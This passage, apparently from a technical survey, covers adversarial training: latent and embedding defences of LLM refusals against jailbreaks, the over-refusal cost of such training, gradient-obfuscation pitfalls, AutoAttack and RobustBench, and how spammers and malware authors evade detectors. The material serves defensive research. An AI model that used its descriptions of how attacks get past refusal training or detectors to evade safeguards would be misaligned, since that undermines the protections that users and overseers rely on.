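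$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful } x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(h \mid x,\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x,\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless } x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The perturbation $\delta$ makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and training does the reverse. The first term has no lower limit, so cutting the probability of a harmful answer from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ reduces the loss as much as cutting it from 1 to $10^{-10}$, although it makes no practical difference. Training could keep damaging the model for such gains, so some versions stop counting the loss once it is low enough. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) keeps this cut-off but loosens it to preserve the quality of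 answers, whereas Hu and colleagues removed it because the model became more robust without it.

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. Suppose the original model answers a harmless request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.04 if the new model refuses 20% of the time and 1.76 if it refuses 90% of the time. As with standard risk in linear regression, the slope is zero at the original model, so small moves barely increase the divergence. The weight $\lambda$ controls how far the model moves beyond these small changes.

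Hu and colleagues measure this divergence without any perturbation, so perturbations occur only with harmful requests, and the model could learn to refuse whenever its activations look unusual. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs harmless requests too, and trains the model to answer them as the original model did without a perturbation. This is close to FARE's objective, with predictions in place of embeddings. But FARE's perturbations can be zero, while these have a fixed size, so the loss doesn't directly cover unperturbed use.

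A limit on $\delta$ also describes poorly what a real attacker can do, because people can type anything. Hu and colleagues point out that models trained on a small set of harmful requests can resist elaborate attacks and still fail on simple rewordings. They use a second language model to generate more varied training prompts. Under their theorem, if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the distribution of generated prompts is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the real one, the adversarial risk on real prompts is within 0.2 of the risk on generated ones, but nobody knows the real distribution well enough to check that distance. Chen and colleagues also broaden the training, using several perturbations that lead to different kinds of harmful answer.

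### What language models give up

Most of the training data preserves ordinary behaviour. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), latent adversarial training uses about 150,000 harmless examples and 4,500 harmful ones, and the embedding version uses 200,000 harmless examples and 500 harmful ones.

Reports differ on how well this works. *Latent Personality Alignment* finds that the embedding version makes a model reasonably resistant to attacks but still significantly less useful. The method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the hardest examples. It lowers attack success, while usefulness falls about as much as with earlier embedding methods. Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school-level science, mathematics and truthfulness questions, on the quality of their answers, and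 on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They report much better resistance to jailbreaks, with usefulness preserved and no excessive refusals.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that adversarial training often improves both robustness and ordinary performance in models that only score text, such as those that rank search results. However, training against swapped words did not reliably protect the models against inserted text.

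Refusing harmless requests is the most direct counterpart of lost standard accuracy. A model that refuses everything is robust but useless, like the classifier that always answers "positive". *CHASE* (2026) trains a model on attacks written as text. The trained model complied with only 76% of 25 harmless requests for definitions in XSTest, a test of excessive refusals. It also refused too often when a harmless request involved fiction, role-play or games, which jailbreaks often use as disguises.

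These refusals would barely change an average over ordinary conversations. If requests of these kinds made up one in fifty harmless requests and the model refused 24% of them, its overall refusal rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. The divergence term is a similar average, so it puts little pressure on the model to keep answering these requests. The defender can add more of them to the harmless training data, but has to test the model on them separately to see whether this worked.

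## Surveys of published models and experience with deployed detectors

Measured robustness depends on the attack used, and most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A defence that makes the gradient useless can therefore stop these attacks even when many input changes within the perturbation budget would still fool the model.

Rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels makes the gradient zero, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same.

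Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the workaround that later attacks on MeanSparse also used, which replaces a non-smooth operation with a smooth one only when computing the gradient. Against defences that make random choices, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that run a long computation on each input, which makes gradients vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem so that the attack could bypass the computation. Of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, seven relied on misleading gradients. The new attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on misleading gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

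Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network work better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes that the gradient attack missed.
- Increasing the budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each sign shows that the attack is missing changes it should have found, but the absence of these signs is only weak evidence that the attack is working properly. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist does not catch every misleading gradient.

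### AutoAttack

Gradients can also mislead by accident. Let $z_i$ be the network's logit for class $i$, $p_i$ the corresponding probability and $y$ the correct class. The gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla z_i.$$

If the correct class's logit is 10 higher than every other, the wrong classes have probabilities of about 0.00005 or less, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's answers, but it shrinks the wrong classes' probabilities to around $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero, so the gradient disappears.

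This happened with a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%. The true figure is at most 40.2%, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

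1. A version of projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, continuing from the best point so far.
2. The same method uses a different loss, which divides the correct class's lead by the spread of the top logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the answer.
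4. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

Using several attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. On another CIFAR-10 network, with 79.3% standard accuracy, FAB did not lower accuracy at all, while Square Attack lowered it to 20.4%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without adjusting it for any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One digit classifier fell from a published 64.3% to zero.

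Using only the fastest part of AutoAttack still overstates robustness. In experiments from April 2026, reported in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 70.3% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network with the cross-entropy attack and 67.3% with the nine-target attack, which took seven times as long. On CIFAR-100, the difference for a larger network was 5.4 points. Starting with the cross-entropy loss and then switching to the rescaled loss closed most of these gaps with almost no extra computation.

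### The leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimization problem for each input, because no standard test is reliable for them. It therefore has no entries for randomized smoothing. The leaderboard flags a result as unreliable if Square Attack finds noticeably more failures than the gradient attacks did, and it also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has measured with other attacks.

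A network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table shows selected entries as of April 2026.

| CIFAR-10 network | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
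| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| Adaptive Smoothing | 95.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Neural ODE defence | 93.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

Like MeanSparse, the neural ODE defence loses its apparent gain under tailored attacks. It adds a layer based on differential equations to an already robust network. The original network has 66.6% robust accuracy, and under AutoAttack the extra layer appears to add almost five points. But attacks computed on the original network and transferred to the modified one reduce the modified network's accuracy to 64.2%. When a defence modifies a robust network, transferring attacks from the unmodified version is an easy and revealing check.

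Since the work of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points and standard accuracy by more than six. Much of this came from larger networks and more training images, including 300 million synthetic ones for the leading network. That network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network in the first row, but this gap understates the accuracy lost to robustness because the ordinary network is much smaller and had no synthetic images.

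### How much accuracy the published models give up

*VanillaBench* (July 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure this loss of accuracy. Bunzel compared the standard accuracy of all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of several ordinary models. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in percentage points.

| Setting | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Behind best ordinary model | Behind median ordinary model | Behind matched architecture |
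|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The averages include weak and specialized models. The largest shortfall on CIFAR-10, 54.8 points, comes from a small network with only 44.7% standard accuracy, built so that its robustness could be proved. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model. Adaptive Smoothing has the smallest shortfall, 4.3 points, though Bunzel attributes it to MixedNUTS, the other mixing method, whose shortfall is very slightly larger.

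The accuracy gap between a robust model and an ordinary one depends heavily on which ordinary model is chosen. The best ordinary model is often much larger than the robust one and may have been trained on far more data. Bunzel tries to control for data with a second list that excludes models trained on extra images, but the filter doesn't work well. The best ImageNet model on both lists has 91.0% accuracy, which is the score of CoCa, a model trained on billions of images. The gap to the best model therefore includes the effects of size and data as well as robustness.

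Matching the architecture removes some of this, but about half of the matches are approximate. WideResNet-70-16, which many of the leading CIFAR-10 models use, has no published accuracy under ordinary training, so Bunzel uses the 95.3% accuracy of a smaller network, WideResNet-40-8, instead. Compared with that figure, MixedNUTS loses less than 0.2 points. But the ordinary network inside MixedNUTS has 98.5% accuracy, so a defender who already had that network would lose 3.3 points by switching to MixedNUTS. When only exact matches are counted, the average shortfall barely changes on CIFAR-10 (7.9 points) but falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100.

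Even exact matches don't control for training. Bunzel's reference for WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, while the ordinarily trained network of that architecture on RobustBench has 94.8%. Robust versions also vary. One from 2019 has 89.7% standard and 59.5% robust accuracy, and one from 2023, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 92.4% and 67.3%. Depending on which pair one compares, robustness costs this architecture anywhere from 2.3 to 6.3 points. (Some of the survey's figure captions are also wrong. One says that no CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% standard accuracy, which is well below the average in its own table.)

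### Why a survey cannot replace a matched experiment

A defender can use the survey to see which published models are available. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nobody had published a robust model within four points of the best ordinary one. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from robust training.

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have an average standard accuracy of 93.7%, about six points above the average for all 98. This is more likely to be because better architectures, more data and longer training improve both robustness and accuracy than because robustness itself improves accuracy. Those shared improvements would hide a trade-off within any one training setup.

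To measure that trade-off, a researcher has to train the same architecture on the same data, with and without attacks, and tune both versions equally well. The comparison by Jeddi and colleagues comes closer to this than the survey does. Their CIFAR-10 network lost 7.7 points of standard accuracy when trained robustly from scratch, almost exactly the survey's architecture-matched average. The agreement is partly luck, because the survey's figure depends so much on its references. Even a perfectly matched experiment would measure only the accuracy lost with that training method, and couldn't rule out an equally robust model with higher accuracy.

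Lower accuracy is one of several drawbacks of adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found that most of the networks trained against per-pixel attacks were underconfident. Their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Rescaling the confidence after training removed much of this difference. These networks were also worse at recognizing that an image belonged to none of the classes they knew.

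### Robustness to other attacks

A network trained against one kind of attack may have little protection against another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every value by about 2.3/255, which is well within a per-pixel budget of 8/255, or change a single value by 0.5, which is about 16 times the per-pixel budget.

Robustness proofs transfer just as poorly between types of change. A proof for per-pixel changes of up to 8/255 covers every Euclidean change of length up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. A proof for that full budget covers per-pixel changes of only up to 2.3/255. A model can be robust beyond these guarantees, so its actual robustness has to be measured.

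*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks under several norms and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms. The gap is large, but its size depends on the budget chosen for each norm. The paper's reference data also contain at least one error, listing 64.6% robust accuracy for a network that has 60.7% on the leaderboard.

Training at a larger scale can improve robustness to several kinds of attack at once. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) trained a large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion image-text pairs. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet beat the previous records by 11.4 points against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, 14.2 points against attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change, and 12.9 points against attacks that limit the total change. These gains don't show how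 much accuracy on unaltered images the model lost by being trained for robustness, because an ordinary model of the same size would also benefit from the extra data.

Unlike adversarial perturbations, natural changes to an image aren't chosen to cause errors. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy were also more accurate on blurred or noisy images and on newly collected photographs. The more robust networks tend to be more accurate in general, so this correlation doesn't establish that robust training helped.

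### The limit set by misleading images

Robust accuracy can't reach 100% if some attacks really do change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the limit in two ways. First, they trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fit implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the leading network. An extrapolation this long is fragile, and it assumes that training methods don't improve.

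Second, they took the 2,629 test images that the leading network got wrong under AutoAttack and asked three people to classify the altered versions. The three got 64% right on average. If people got all the other images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

The attack accounts for only part of the missing 9.5 points. The same people scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions, so they would have misread roughly 300 of these tiny, blurry photographs anyway. The attack accounts for about 660 errors, or 6.6% of the test set. The three people also belonged to the research team, and the attack was aimed at the network, so the test doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

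Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few answers from people or from GPT-4 matched the original label. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect changed the image to show a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.5%. Invalid test images therefore explain some, but not most, of the remaining shortfall on the leaderboard.

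These images also weaken the argument of Yang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a perfect robust classifier to exist. They measured distances between real photographs, but an altered photograph can be far from every real photograph of a horse and still look like a horse to people.

### Spam and malware detectors

Image benchmarks limit how much each pixel can change, whereas a malware author has to keep the altered program working. Adding content is often easy because the author can insert code that never runs, and a detector that reads the code without running it will count the new instructions along with the old. Removing content is harder because the program may need it. Biggio and Roli describe modelling this by letting the attacker increase such counts but never decrease them.

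A *monotone classifier* blocks every attack of this kind. Let $x$ be the list of counts for a file and $s(x)$ its suspicion score. The classifier is monotone if

$$x \le x' \;\text{ in every entry} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s(x) \le s(x').$$

A linear classifier is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Adding content to a file can only raise the counts, so it can't lower a monotone detector's score. If the detector flags a malicious file, it will also flag every version with added content.

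The drawback is that the detector can't use anything in a file as evidence that the file is safe. Suppose 90% of malware and 20% of safe programs ask to run at startup, while 10% of malware and 80% of safe programs contain a popular code library. Suppose also that the two features are independent within each group.

| Rule | Malware caught | Safe programs flagged | Malware caught after adding the library |
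|---|---|---|---|
| Flag startup requests without the library | 81% | 4% | 0% |
| Flag all startup requests (monotone) | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Flag a random fifth of startup requests (monotone) | 18% | 4% | 18% |

An ordinary detector treats the library as a sign that a program is safe, so an attacker can defeat it by including the library. The monotone detector resists this attack but has either five times as many false alarms or a far lower detection rate. The loss is so large here because there is only one suspicious feature, whereas a detector with many can combine them to reduce false alarms. A company can also run a monotone model alongside others, as Microsoft said in 2019 it was doing in its Defender antivirus.

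The guarantee depends on the features. When a spammer adds text to a message, the count of suspicious words cannot fall, but their share of the message can, so a detector based on shares loses the protection. No monotone detector protects against an attacker who removes or disguises suspicious content.

In spam filters and Android malware detectors, spreading the weights evenly across features forces an attacker to change many of them, which gives some protection against both additions and removals. Biggio and Roli report that, for these tasks, choosing the weights with a penalty derived from robustness theory works significantly better than the earlier rules of thumb. The defender can also require all weights to be non-negative and cap their size, so that adding features never helps the attacker and each removal helps only a little.

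Spammers have used both kinds of change. According to Biggio and Roli, they added words typical of legitimate email, which a monotone filter would withstand, and misspelled words typical of spam, which might get past such a filter. Around 2005 they began putting the whole message inside an image, so text filters had no text to analyze. Filter designers responded by extracting text from images and keeping signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and designers turned to classifiers based on the images' visual features.

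None of these tricks resembles a small change within a fixed norm. The spammers needed people to be able to read the message, but had no reason to keep it close to the original. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that attackers should make the smallest change that works. An attacker who wants to get past a detector reliably will push the score as far as the constraints allow. In this history, attackers change parts of the input that a benchmark would hold fixed, but we can't tell from it how often they use gradients or other optimization methods.

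Testing a detector only against familiar attacks can still be misleading. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov found that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. They suggested that the detector's complex transformation of the features made it hard to evade. Biggio and Roli attribute the low success rate to the attack, which was better suited to linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient attack designed for nonlinear models and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.
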